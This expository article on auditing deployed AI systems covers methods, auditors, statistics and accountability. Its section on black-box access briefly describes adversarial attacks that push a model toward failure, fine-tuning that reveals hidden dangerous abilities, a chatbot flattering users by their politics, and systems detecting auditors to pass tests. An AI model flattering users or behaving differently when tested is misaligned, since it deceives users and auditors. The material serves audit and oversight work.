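# Algorithmic auditing of deployed AI systems: methods, auditors, records and accountability

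## What is an algorithmic audit, and what is accountability?

An algorithmic audit is an assessment that measures an AI system, or the organisation running it, against a stated standard, so that someone has to answer for what the system does. Employers use AI systems to screen job applicants, banks use them to decide on loans, and online platforms use them to choose what people see. The people affected rarely know how the system reached its result. Lawmakers have turned to audits as one remedy. New York City requires bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to submit to independent auditors. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, observe that people now use the word "audit" for almost any empirical study of an algorithm.

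A woman over 55 applied online to iTutorGroup, a company that hired tutors to teach English to students in China, and its software rejected her immediately. About a day later she reapplied with the same details but a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces US law on job discrimination, sued in May 2022. According to HR Dive, the agency alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed the software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that more than 200 people had been rejected this way. iTutorGroup denied the allegations and settled for $365,000. The law firm Akin Gump, in *EEOC Settles Over Recruiting Software in Possible First Ever AI Related Case*, cautioned that it was unclear what AI, if any, the company had used. Software can apply a fixed age limit without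 AI, and the effect on applicants is much the same.

### The parts of an audit

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with accountability as its explicit or implied aim.

An algorithmic audit must target a specific deployed system, such as iTutorGroup's screening software. Studies of "hiring algorithms" in general don't count, nor do studies of a toy model that a researcher trained to make a point. Auditors can sometimes test a stand-in for the system. For example, auditors of the exam-monitoring product Proctorio tested OpenCV, the open-source software that Proctorio was built on.

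An audit's standard is the set of expectations it checks a system against. It can be a loose list of ethical principles or an exact threshold such as the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb under which a group's selection rate suggests adverse impact if it falls below 80 percent of the most selected group's rate. For iTutorGroup, the standard was a statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967. A statute has to be translated into specific criteria before anyone can test software against it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) calls for criteria that an auditor can apply unambiguously with the evidence available. "Treats older applicants fairly" is too ambiguous to qualify. A suitable criterion would be "gives the same answer when only the date of birth changes", which also makes clear what evidence the auditor should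 collect.

Birhane and colleagues require only that auditors work separately from the team that built the system, even if both work for the same company. Their requirement about purpose is stricter, because an assessment counts as an audit only if it informs a judgment with consequences. They therefore left out many academic papers that study fairness in the abstract.

Lam and colleagues use a much stricter definition. Their "criterion audit" requires formal access to the system, trained and accredited auditors, some publication of the results, and a definite outcome such as pass or fail. A journalist's investigation of a hiring tool from outside would not qualify. They model their definition on the financial audit, which exists to reassure investors and regulators. They also work at BABL AI, a company that performs bias audits, so the definition fits the service they know. They concede that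 other researchers widely cite outsiders' investigations as exemplary audits. The broader definition is more useful for accountability, because a company with something to hide is unlikely to offer formal access.

*Addressing the regulatory gap*, a 2024 paper on auditing in the EU, sorts audits into three classes by the auditor's contractual relationship to the developer. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines its own system. In a second-party audit, a contractor such as a large consulting firm examines it for a fee. In a third-party audit, the examiner has no contract with the developer. If iTutorGroup's own compliance staff had checked the software, that would have been a first-party audit, and a check by a newspaper would have been a third-party one. The terms "internal" and "external" are less precise. Birhane and colleagues call a hired firm an internal auditor, even where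 the law describes it as independent, while Lam and colleagues would call the same firm external if strict safeguards kept it free of conflicts of interest. Readers told that a tool passed an "external audit" therefore still need to know who hired the auditor.

### What an audit is not

A pre-release evaluation is a developer's test of whether a system works well enough to launch. Audits can also take place before a system is used. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats as audits the validation studies that forensic laboratories run on DNA-analysis software before using it in criminal cases. Evaluations and audits differ in whose standard applies and who has to answer for the result. If the EEOC's account is right, iTutorGroup's software would have passed a pre-launch check by one of the company's engineers that it rejected every woman of 55 or over, because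 the check would have applied the company's own standard.

In continuous monitoring, the operator tracks figures while the system runs, such as the weekly share of women aged 55 or older who get an interview. By the EEOC's account, that figure would have been close to zero at iTutorGroup, and anyone who looked at it would have had reason to ask why. But monitoring has no natural end, there is no pass or fail until somebody sets a threshold, and usually only people who work for the operator are watching.

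An impact assessment examines what a system might do to people. According to Lam and colleagues, its output is open-ended, such as a ranked list of risks, whereas an audit ends in a determination. An assessment of the iTutorGroup tool might have listed age discrimination as a risk and recommended removing the date-of-birth field, but it would not have determined whether the tool broke the law.

A certification is a formal statement that something met a standard, and a certifier may issue one on the strength of an audit. The EU's AI Act requires a similar process, the conformity assessment, for high-risk systems before they go on the market. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that hiring tools fall in that category. In certain cases a "notified body", an independent organisation that a member state appoints, examines the technical documentation and the procedures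 behind the system. An applicant rejected by a certified hiring tool would learn from the certificate that the tool met the standard when someone checked, but nothing about her own rejection.

These boundaries are contested. *Addressing the regulatory gap* counts risk assessments, conformity assessments and certification as types of audit, and in practice one engagement may combine several of them. It is safer to ignore the label and check whether anyone outside the engineering team compared the system with a standard and reached a finding that somebody must respond to.

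### Logs and audit reports

A log is a record of events that a system writes automatically while it runs. An audit report is the auditor's written account of what they tested, how they tested it, and what they found. The term "audit record" covers logs, audit reports, and their supporting documents.

iTutorGroup's software could have kept a log with one line per application: the time, the date of birth, the outcome. Nothing in such a file would mark a rejection as unlawful. Somebody would have to choose a standard, compare applicants who differed only in age, and write down the method and the result, and at that point the log would have become evidence for a report. The two also call for trust in different people. A reader of the report relies on the auditor's choices, and a reader of the log relies on whoever designed and stored it, which is normally the company under examination.

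Verma and colleagues use "auditability" to mean the conditions that make an audit possible, including documentation, traceable data and access to logs. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation and logs, but a provider can do so without anyone auditing the system. Some audits can also be done without these records, as when the iTutorGroup applicant had only her own two applications and the answers to them.

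### Accountability as a relationship

"Accountability" began as a bookkeeping word. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, follows other scholars in tracing it to Norman England, where William I made landholders declare their possessions to royal agents. Citizens now expect rulers to account to them instead. Bovens complains that the word has become a dustbin for good intentions, and proposes a narrower definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

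The forum can be a court, a parliament, a regulator or even a journalist, but the account must go to somebody in particular, so publication alone is not enough. Bovens argues that transparency gives a forum material but does not guarantee that any forum will scrutinise it. Consequences can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like a ruined reputation. Scholars have disputed whether the definition should include consequences, since one could say that reporting and debating are enough. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being answerable from giving information voluntarily. The actor must know that a sanction is possible, even if none is imposed.

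In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) applies this account to AI as a sequence: a request for an explanation, a response, a debate, a judgment, a sanction, and an update to the system. Kun adds the update because looking back is meant to improve later conduct. Kun also observes that writing on AI tends to focus on the request and the response and neglect the debate.

The actor has to be an organisation, because software cannot justify its conduct or pay a fine. It may be the provider, which makes or serves the system, or the deployer, which uses it on or for other people. When both are involved, a forum faces what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what. In the iTutorGroup case, the EEOC sued three affiliated companies even though the alleged rule was simple.

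An audit covers only part of this scheme. It describes conduct and compares it with a standard, which gives a forum something to ask about and a basis for judging. By itself, it cannot make the company explain anything, and it imposes no consequences. Public audit offices have long had the same limits. Bovens notes that they expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them, and depend on parliament to put pressure on the minister. A regulator that can both audit and fine a company combines the roles of auditor and forum, while a university researcher who audits the same company may not get a reply from it.

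### From event to consequence

Bovens's account starts when a forum calls on an actor. With automated systems, things often go wrong earlier, because nobody kept a record or nobody outside could see it. A chain of six links covers the whole distance. The right-hand column draws on the summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc.*

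| Link | What has to happen | In the iTutorGroup case |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The system does something to someone | The software rejects an applicant over 55 |
| Record | Some trace of it survives | Two applications and two different answers |
| Access | Someone able to examine the system or the trace can reach it | The applicant can apply again and compare |
| Finding | Someone measures the trace against a standard | The EEOC alleges a breach of the 1967 Act |
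| Forum | A body that can demand an answer takes up the finding | The EEOC, then a federal court in New York |
| Consequence | The actor pays, changes or stops | $365,000, and a ban on asking for birth dates before a job offer |

If any link in this chain had been missing, nobody would have answered for the rejection. Without a copy of her first application, the woman would have had little more than a suspicion. If the software had blocked repeat applications, the proof might still have been in the company's log, but she could not have read it. If she had put the second answer down to luck, she would have had two results but would not have drawn a finding from them.

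Political decisions can break the later links. In September 2025 the EEOC planned to close nearly all pending charges that rested solely on unintentional discrimination, according to an internal memo described in Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). Workers would get a letter allowing them to sue within 90 days. The iTutorGroup complaint alleged a deliberate age limit, so the plan would not apply to a case like it. But if a tool had learned to score older people lower without anyone intending it, a worker with equally good evidence would have to sue without the agency.

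Standards can also be withdrawn. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported in mid-2026 that the EEOC intended to rescind interpretive parts of the federal guidelines on employee selection, which tell employers how to justify a hiring procedure that disadvantages one group. The agency's agenda projected final action for November 2026.

As for the last stage, iTutorGroup had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States when the court approved the settlement in September 2023, so the rules on future hiring would affect it only if it started again. Without the settlement payment, the company could have gone through every earlier stage spending almost nothing beyond its lawyers' fees.

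### Origins in paired testing

The applicant's second application was an informal version of a test long used to detect discrimination. In the 1940s and 1950s, according to Vecchione and colleagues, American civic groups worked with researchers to document racial discrimination. No statute yet prohibited it, so the groups could not sue and hoped to persuade instead. From the 1960s, fair housing groups sent out pairs of testers who matched on paper except for one characteristic, such as race. *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014), from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), describes this method. HUD took it nationwide in 1977. Its report *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979) drew on 300 Black and 300 white testers, who answered newspaper advertisements in 40 metropolitan areas. In 1991 the Urban Institute, a research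 organisation, applied the method to hiring and had ten pairs of male students apply for 476 entry-level jobs in Washington and Chicago. White applicants received offers 15 percent of the time and Black applicants 5 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hiring Study Finds Strong Anti-Black Bias*. Live testers usually know what the study is about, and their expectations may affect how they behave. Researchers later turned to fictitious résumés, which they could match more closely and send out by the thousand.

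In 2014, *Auditing Algorithms*, by Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, proposed applying the method to online platforms. Its opening example was SABRE, the flight-booking system in which American Airlines ranked its own flights above better ones, until US regulators in 1984 required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria. Housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an audit of a search engine with most of the market amounts to an accusation against one named company, which can be expected to fight back. Sandvig and colleagues also doubted that reading the code would reveal much, because it was unlikely to contain an explicit instruction to discriminate. iTutorGroup's software came close to containing one, if the EEOC was right. For cases where discrimination is harder to detect, they outlined five audit designs, ranging from inspecting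 the code to paying ordinary people to use a platform and report what they see.

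## What do audits examine, and how?

Before choosing among the methods of collecting evidence that Sandvig and colleagues outlined, an auditor has to decide which part of a system to examine. A tool that scores job applicants involves the CVs its developer used as training data, the resulting model, the scores applicants receive, the recruiters who read those scores, and the company responsible for overseeing the process. An audit that finds no problem in one of these parts can miss harm caused by another.

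### Possible targets

Training data is the collection of examples from which a model learns. An auditor who has it can check, for example, whether it includes enough women or contains illegal material, but can't tell from the data alone how the finished model will behave. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, explain that developers who make different technical choices can turn identical data into models that differ widely in accuracy and fairness. A balanced dataset therefore doesn't prove that a hiring tool is fair. Most companies don't disclose their training data. According to Birhane and colleagues, many data auditors study open datasets instead and try to generalise from them to the industry.

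Testing the finished model avoids this problem, because the auditor examines what will actually score people and can try cases that haven't come up yet. But the test leaves out everything the employer adds, such as the cutoff for interviews. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve, and women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation below men's. If the employer interviews everyone above the men's median, women get interviews at about 84 percent of the men's rate. If it interviews only those who score high enough to be in the top 5 percent of men, the figure drops to about 65 percent. The same model passes the four-fifths rule with the first cutoff and fails it with the second. An auditor also can't learn from a model why its developers built it that way, which matters because, as Cen and Alur note, much of US law takes intent into account.

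An audit of outcomes in use looks at what happened to real applicants, so its results include the effects of the employer's cut-off and the recruiters' habits. But auditors can't tell from a gap in outcomes alone what caused it. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the example of a system whose results correlate with gender only because gender correlates with education, which may be relevant to the task. A model can also treat groups differently and still produce equal outcomes, when the advantage it gives a group on one feature offsets the penalty on another.

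How people use the system is harder to audit. Recruiters given the same score may treat it as anything from a hint to the final decision. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) want auditors to check how users understand and trust a model's recommendations, and whether they defer to them too readily, but concede that no good benchmarks exist for this. Some researchers ask people directly. Birhane and colleagues describe an audit of child-welfare algorithms that consisted of workshops with front-line workers and affected families. Such workshops can reveal problems that nobody recorded as data, but not how common those problems are.

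An audit's findings can also depend on whether the auditor judges the tool alone or the whole procedure it belongs to. Under guidelines published by the EEOC (2024), if an employer's total selection process has no adverse impact on a group, federal agencies will usually not expect the employer to evaluate each component. A screening tool could therefore reject far too many women, who would never get an interview, and the totals would still show no adverse impact if a later interview round favoured the women who remained.

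Finally, an auditor can examine the organisation's controls, including who approved the system, what it logs, and what staff did about complaints. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI developers, would give auditors access to internal documents, including incident reports, risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs. Such documents can show that a company knew about a fault, which is very hard to establish from outside. But they may lack detail, as Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional. Even a complete file contains only what people wrote down, and a company with an exemplary approval process can still be running a biased tool.

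Auditors tend to examine what they have the tools to examine. An auditor with a fairness toolkit, for example, may measure fairness even if the complaints are about something else. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 tools for audit work and interviewed 35 practitioners. They found many tools for evaluating systems but only 45 for discovering harms.

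### Paired inputs

The simplest design adapts the paired tests used in housing and hiring. The auditor gives the software two copies of a CV that differ only in a name or a date of birth. One pair proves little, since many language models give slightly different answers to the same question. So the auditor repeats the test with many CVs and submits some identical copies to measure how much the scores vary without any change to the CV. With enough CVs, the auditor can assign names or dates of birth at random instead of matching pairs.

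In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five widely used models score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with the applicants' apparent race and gender assigned at random. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. The researchers estimate that this could change a candidate's probability of being hired by one to three percentage points.

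Because the names were assigned at random, nothing else about the applicants can explain the difference. But the researchers wrote the models' instructions themselves, so the result may not hold for an employer's product that gives the same model different instructions or hides names from it.

### Simulated users

Paired inputs work poorly on services that adapt to each user over time, such as video feeds. For these, auditors create fake accounts, known as sock puppets, and have a program operate them. The program gives each account a history by watching certain videos, then records what the feed shows next. The auditors label the recorded videos and compare the accounts.

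*TikTok's Recommendations Skewed Towards Republican Content During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes 323 experiments run on TikTok before and just after the election. The researchers' accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia watched about 394,000 videos. Accounts that started with Republican videos received about 11.8 percent more content matching their side than accounts that started with Democratic ones. The difference persisted after the researchers controlled for the videos' popularity.

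Because the researchers controlled each account's history, they could rule out the explanation that Republicans and Democrats behave differently on TikTok. But a bot follows a script and doesn't get bored or search for something else, so the experiment measures what the feed offers a certain kind of account, not what an average voter sees. Platforms may also detect and block bots.

### Scraped outputs

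In a scraping audit, a program sends a long list of requests to a public service and saves every page that comes back. The auditor decides in advance how to classify the pages' contents, then tallies each category. For *Google's Top Search Result? Surprise! It's Google*, Jeffries and Yin (2020), two journalists at The Markup, collected the results of more than 15,000 popular searches and measured how much of the first page each kind of result took up on a phone. Google's own properties and its "direct answers" took up 41 percent.

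The findings depend almost entirely on the classification. Google could object that a direct answer is a convenience for the user, not an advertisement for itself, and saving more pages would not settle that disagreement. The method also captures what a program sees without a personal history, so it works for studying page layout but much less well for studying how a service treats different people.

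### Donated data

Auditors can find out what real people see by collecting data from volunteers, who install a browser extension that records part of their use or download their own data from the platform and hand it over. For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), the Mozilla Foundation distributed an extension that let people report videos they regretted watching. More than 37,000 people took part and sent in 3,362 reports from 91 countries. YouTube's algorithm had recommended 71 percent of the reported videos.

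That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the videos the volunteers watched came from recommendations. If that share was also about 71 percent, the recommended videos were no worse than the others. The volunteers had also chosen to join a project with "regrets" in its title. Donated data is good evidence that something happens to real users, but weak evidence of how often it happens to users in general.

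### The deployer's own records

Organisations usually keep records of their automated decisions, and sometimes of what happened afterwards. An auditor can obtain the decisions, match them to later events, and compare error rates between groups. The best-known example is *Machine Bias* (2016), by Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica. It examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who had not reoffended, the tool had rated 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants.

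The tool's developer replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that the two sides reached opposite conclusions from the same data because they had chosen different definitions of fairness.

A small example shows how both can be right. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 50 people reoffend in group A and 20 in group B. A tool flags 50 people in A, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 people in B, of whom 12 reoffend. Its flags are equally reliable in both groups, since 60 percent of the people flagged reoffend. But the tool wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in A who did not reoffend, or 40 percent, and only 8 of the 80 in B, or 10 percent. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot equalise the reliability of its flags, the rate of wrongful flags and the rate of missed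 reoffenders all at once. More data won't change this. Somebody has to choose which standard to apply, and an audit is incomplete if it doesn't state that choice.

Hiring records also lack some of the information needed to measure bias. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) lists a measure called the equal opportunity difference, which compares how often a tool selects the qualified members of each group. To compute it, an auditor needs to know who was qualified. Employers learn how well the people they hired perform, but almost never how well the people they rejected would have performed.

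### Code, weights and documents

Auditors can examine a system's internals if the company cooperates, or after a leak or a public release. They can trace how the system's parts fit together by reading its code. Cen and Alur recount that when the social media platform X published much of its recommendation code, readers could learn that about half of a user's feed came from accounts the user followed and the rest from elsewhere. But X didn't publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so readers couldn't work out how the system would rank a particular post.

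Design documents can reveal more than code. Around 2017, one formula behind Facebook's News Feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". Cen and Alur write that this unintentionally amplified emotional content, and that Facebook's data scientists found posts with many angry reactions more likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of the weighting from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor with access to the formula could have asked the company to justify it years earlier.

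A dataset is the better example of a full inspection with a definite result. Thiel (2023), then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched LAION-5B, an open collection of more than five billion links to captioned images that developers had used to train image generators. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, he reported more than 3,000 entries that he suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites the finding as one that earlier users of such datasets had overlooked. The finding would have been extremely hard to establish by prompting an image generator.

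### The impact ratio and the size of the sample

Audits of selection decisions often rely on a single number, the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.8.

The employer's ratio is exactly 0.8, and the EEOC's wording of the four-fifths rule covers only ratios below or above that. If the employer had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would be 0.78 and the employer would fail the test.

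It seems wrong that so much should depend on one applicant, and a significance test explains why. The test asks how often a gap this large would arise by chance if the employer were really selecting men and women at the same rate. Overall, 90 of 200 applicants got through, a rate of 0.45. The test divides the gap between the two groups by the amount of variation that chance alone would be expected to produce:

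z = (0.50 − 0.40) / √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.4

By convention, a gap counts as significant if z is above about 1.96, a size that would occur by chance one time in twenty. A z of 1.4 would occur by chance about one time in six, so with 100 men and 100 women, this result could easily be luck.

If the employer had ten times as many applicants and selected 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, the ratio would still be 0.8, but z would be about 4.5, and chance would produce such a gap less than once in 100,000 tries. At these selection rates, the result becomes significant with about 190 applicants in each group.

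The table adds two cases where the threshold gives the wrong result, one in each direction. The last column gives a 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data.

| Applicants in each group | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z | Plausible range of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.33 to 1.47 |
| 100 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 1.4 | 0.59 to 1.09 |
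| 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 4.5 | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 0.90 | 7.1 | 0.87 to 0.93 |

The employer with 20 applicants in each group fails the four-fifths rule because of a difference of three people. The one with 10,000 passes comfortably, although it selected 500 fewer women than men, a gap that chance does not plausibly explain. Ferrara likewise criticizes fixed thresholds in general for raising false alarms about small groups and missing real disparities in large ones. The problem gets worse when auditors examine combinations of traits, such as Black women over 40, because each added trait makes the groups smaller.

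Auditors should report the ratio as well as significance, because the ratio measures how big a gap is, while the test measures how sure one can be that there is a gap at all. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) relies on the ratio because even minor differences become significant once there are thousands of applicants. In the third row of the table, for example, with 1,000 applicants in each group, it is practically certain that the employer selects women at a lower rate, but the true ratio could still be above or below 0.8.

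According to the EEOC, a gap too small to breach the four-fifths rule may still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small. Software developers have tended to apply the 0.8 threshold without these exceptions. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) objects to fairness toolkits that label the ratio of selection rates "disparate impact", which is the name of a legal doctrine. In court, the suitable test depends on the facts, and judges look less favourably on the four-fifths rule than on significance tests. The statistics only open the case, and the employer can then defend the procedure.

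The disparate impact doctrine would survive the EEOC's plan to withdraw its guidelines. It is part of the statute, as National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains, so private plaintiffs and state agencies could still rely on it. A separate proposal may matter more to auditors because it would end the duty to keep records that permit analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. Nobody can calculate an impact ratio without those records, and missing demographic data is already a common obstacle. Under the existing guidelines, agencies may infer adverse impact if an employer keeps no such data and has too few members of a group on its staff.

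Significance tests are biased in a way that depends on what the auditor presumes, which Cen and Alur compare to the burden of proof in law. Normally the auditor presumes that the tool complies and looks for strong enough evidence that it doesn't. A company then does best by handing over as little data as possible, because a small sample rarely produces a significant result. If the auditor presumes that the tool does not comply, the company has to supply enough data to prove that it does. Cen and Alur also point out that a test can never confirm what the auditor presumed. An auditor who finds no significant gap between 100 men and 100 women has not shown that the tool is fair, so a report that presents the result as proof of fairness is misleading.

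### Is black-box access enough?

Four of the six designs need only the access an ordinary user has. With this access, which auditors call black-box access, they can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets them see the model's weights and internal calculations, and modify the model. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system.

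"Grey-box" access falls between black-box and white-box access, but definitions of it differ. For Casper and colleagues, it means a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to different answers. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means access to the deployer's logs, its instructions to the model and its records of what the model did, without any of the internals. In an audit report, the term could mean either.

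Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and they can miss failures that only an odd combination of words will trigger. A finite number of queries can prove that a fault exists but not, without further assumptions, that none does. If an auditor sends 3,000 random queries and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still, statistically, be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, a service that answers a million queries a day would fail 1,000 times daily, not counting failures that people deliberately cause.

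With white-box access, meaning access to a model's internals, auditors don't have to guess which inputs will make it fail. A program can calculate which small change to an input would push the model furthest towards a bad answer, and repeat the step until the model fails. Casper and colleagues observe that several of the most effective attacks on closed models were first developed this way on open models, and then worked on the closed ones too. Auditors can also train the model a little further on a few harmful examples, and if a dangerous ability returns quickly, the developer's safety training had only hidden it.

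They also think that looking inside a model can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Their example is a chatbot that may flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. An auditor without inside access can only compare answers, but one with it can check whether the model's internal state reveals if a user said they were conservative or liberal. If it does not, the model lacks the information it would need to adapt its answers. This inference depends on the auditor's instrument being good enough to find the information if it is there, and they acknowledge that these techniques are imperfect.

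They also raise more practical objections. An outside auditor cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it, and the two need different repairs. They also object that a developer who knows the test questions can fix the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

Outsiders have found serious faults with very little access. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru ran 1,270 photographs of members of parliament through three companies' facial analysis software. The programs misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women up to 34.7 percent of the time, and of lighter-skinned men at most 0.8 percent of the time. ProPublica could not send queries to COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool, and worked from records alone. Ojewale and colleagues credit early outside audits of facial recognition and risk scoring with encouraging advocacy and sometimes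 leading to changes in the systems. If regulators had insisted on full access before taking an audit seriously, companies could have dismissed both studies by refusing to cooperate.

Cen and Alur give further arguments for treating black-box access as the minimum. They argue that testing a system's answers shows its behaviour directly, while training data and code give only clues to it. The same test works on any product that takes the same kind of input, even after the developer replaces the model, and it doesn't expose trade secrets. But they go too far in writing that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road because their software detected the test, and an AI company that can recognise an auditor's account could do something similar. Cen and Alur list such manipulation among the unsolved problems.

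The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not always sufficient, and Casper and colleagues accept that it is useful. How much access an audit needs depends on what it is meant to establish. To show that a hiring tool selects women less often, an auditor needs outputs and a realistic set of applicants, and the weights would add little. The case for deeper access is strong when an auditor has to show that a capability is absent, for example to support a developer's claim that its model cannot help anyone make a weapon.

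### Secure access

Developers object that deeper access could leak their models. In response, Casper and colleagues describe several ways for an auditor to study a model without obtaining a copy. A developer can offer an interface through which auditors run their own analyses while the weights stay on its servers. Or it can give auditors a mock version of the model and data to write their tests on, then run the finished tests on the real system. Some kinds of internal information would allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

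Auditors can also visit the developer, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors read confidential accounts under contracts that penalise disclosure. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests giving each auditor only the access their task requires. Generalists would read policies and personnel records on ordinary company systems. Technical evaluators would work with weights and security logs in a "clean room" with no outside network connection and no way to export data.

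A newer possibility is the secure enclave, a protected area of a chip where the auditor's test and the company's model can run together without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

Not every audit justifies the expense. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes matching access to risk, with black-box access and minimal information for a minor update to an existing model, and grey-box access and substantial information for a release that is much more capable than the last. Whatever the level of access, Casper and colleagues want auditors to report it along with the methods they used. A finding of no problems is stronger evidence from an auditor who spent a month with the model's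 weights than from one who sent the model a few hundred questions.

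## Who performs audits, and who pays them?

How much an auditor can see depends largely on whom the auditor works for. A company's own staff can usually read the code of its hiring tool. A reporter may have only the public application form, but can publish the findings. The table compares how six kinds of auditor usually work, though individual cases vary a good deal.

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Skill | Legal protection | Power to compel a response |
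|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Usually full | Low, since the employer controls careers and publication | Knows the system well | Authorised to look, but the employer can dismiss them | Whatever management allows |
| Hired firm | What the contract grants | Limited, since the client chooses and pays | Varies, with few common standards | The contract permits the work but may forbid disclosure | Little beyond the contract |
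| Academics | Mostly black-box, sometimes company data | High, unless the company pays or controls the data | Strong on method | Weak | Publicity |
| Journalists and campaign groups | Black-box, public records, volunteers' data | High, though campaigners have causes of their own | Good at finding harm, technical skill varies | Weak | Publicity, sometimes lawsuits |
| Regulators | Legal power to demand records | High towards companies, but exposed to politics | Often short of technical staff | Strong | Orders and fines |
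| Public audit offices | Government records | High towards the agency examined | Strong on administration, less so on models | Strong | Recommendations, with a legislature behind them |

### What auditors report about their work

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) listed 438 people at 189 organisations involved in AI auditing. It draws on interviews with ten leading figures and a questionnaire sent to contacts at all 189 organisations. Of the 152 people who answered the questionnaire, 56 had taken part in an audit. Twelve called themselves first-party auditors, 16 second-party and 11 third-party, and people could choose more than one label.

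No first-party auditors lacked the data or technical access they needed, but 58 percent of second-party and 50 percent of third-party auditors did. Third-party auditors disclosed their results more often. Half said they always did, while 30 percent of the other auditors could do so at most half the time. The groups were so small that one changed answer would move a percentage by at least six points, so the direction of these differences is more reliable than their size.

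Many auditors of all kinds could not make organisations act on their findings. Of the 43 auditors who answered, 28 said they had no commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time, and 23 said they had no power to require changes before deployment. Four in five had recommended changes that were never made.

Most respondents favoured publishing audit results, at least in part. But when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results. Several cited client confidentiality. The auditors ranked cost and reluctance to be audited as their two biggest obstacles. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, told the researchers that company lawyers block internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability around harm".

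The respondents answered before most of today's audit laws took effect. Ninety of them were in the United States, and only one each was in Africa, Asia and South America.

### Internal teams

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed a five-stage process for internal audits. Auditors first set the scope by reviewing what the product is for, whom it might harm, and which of the company's declared principles apply. They then map the people who build the system and those it affects, collect documents about the data and the model, and test the system, including with inputs designed to make it fail. In the final stage, called reflection, they compare the results with the principles and agree on a plan with the engineers to reduce the risks. The process borrows from aerospace and medical devices, where engineers record design decisions,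 and it takes place before launch, when faults are easier to fix.

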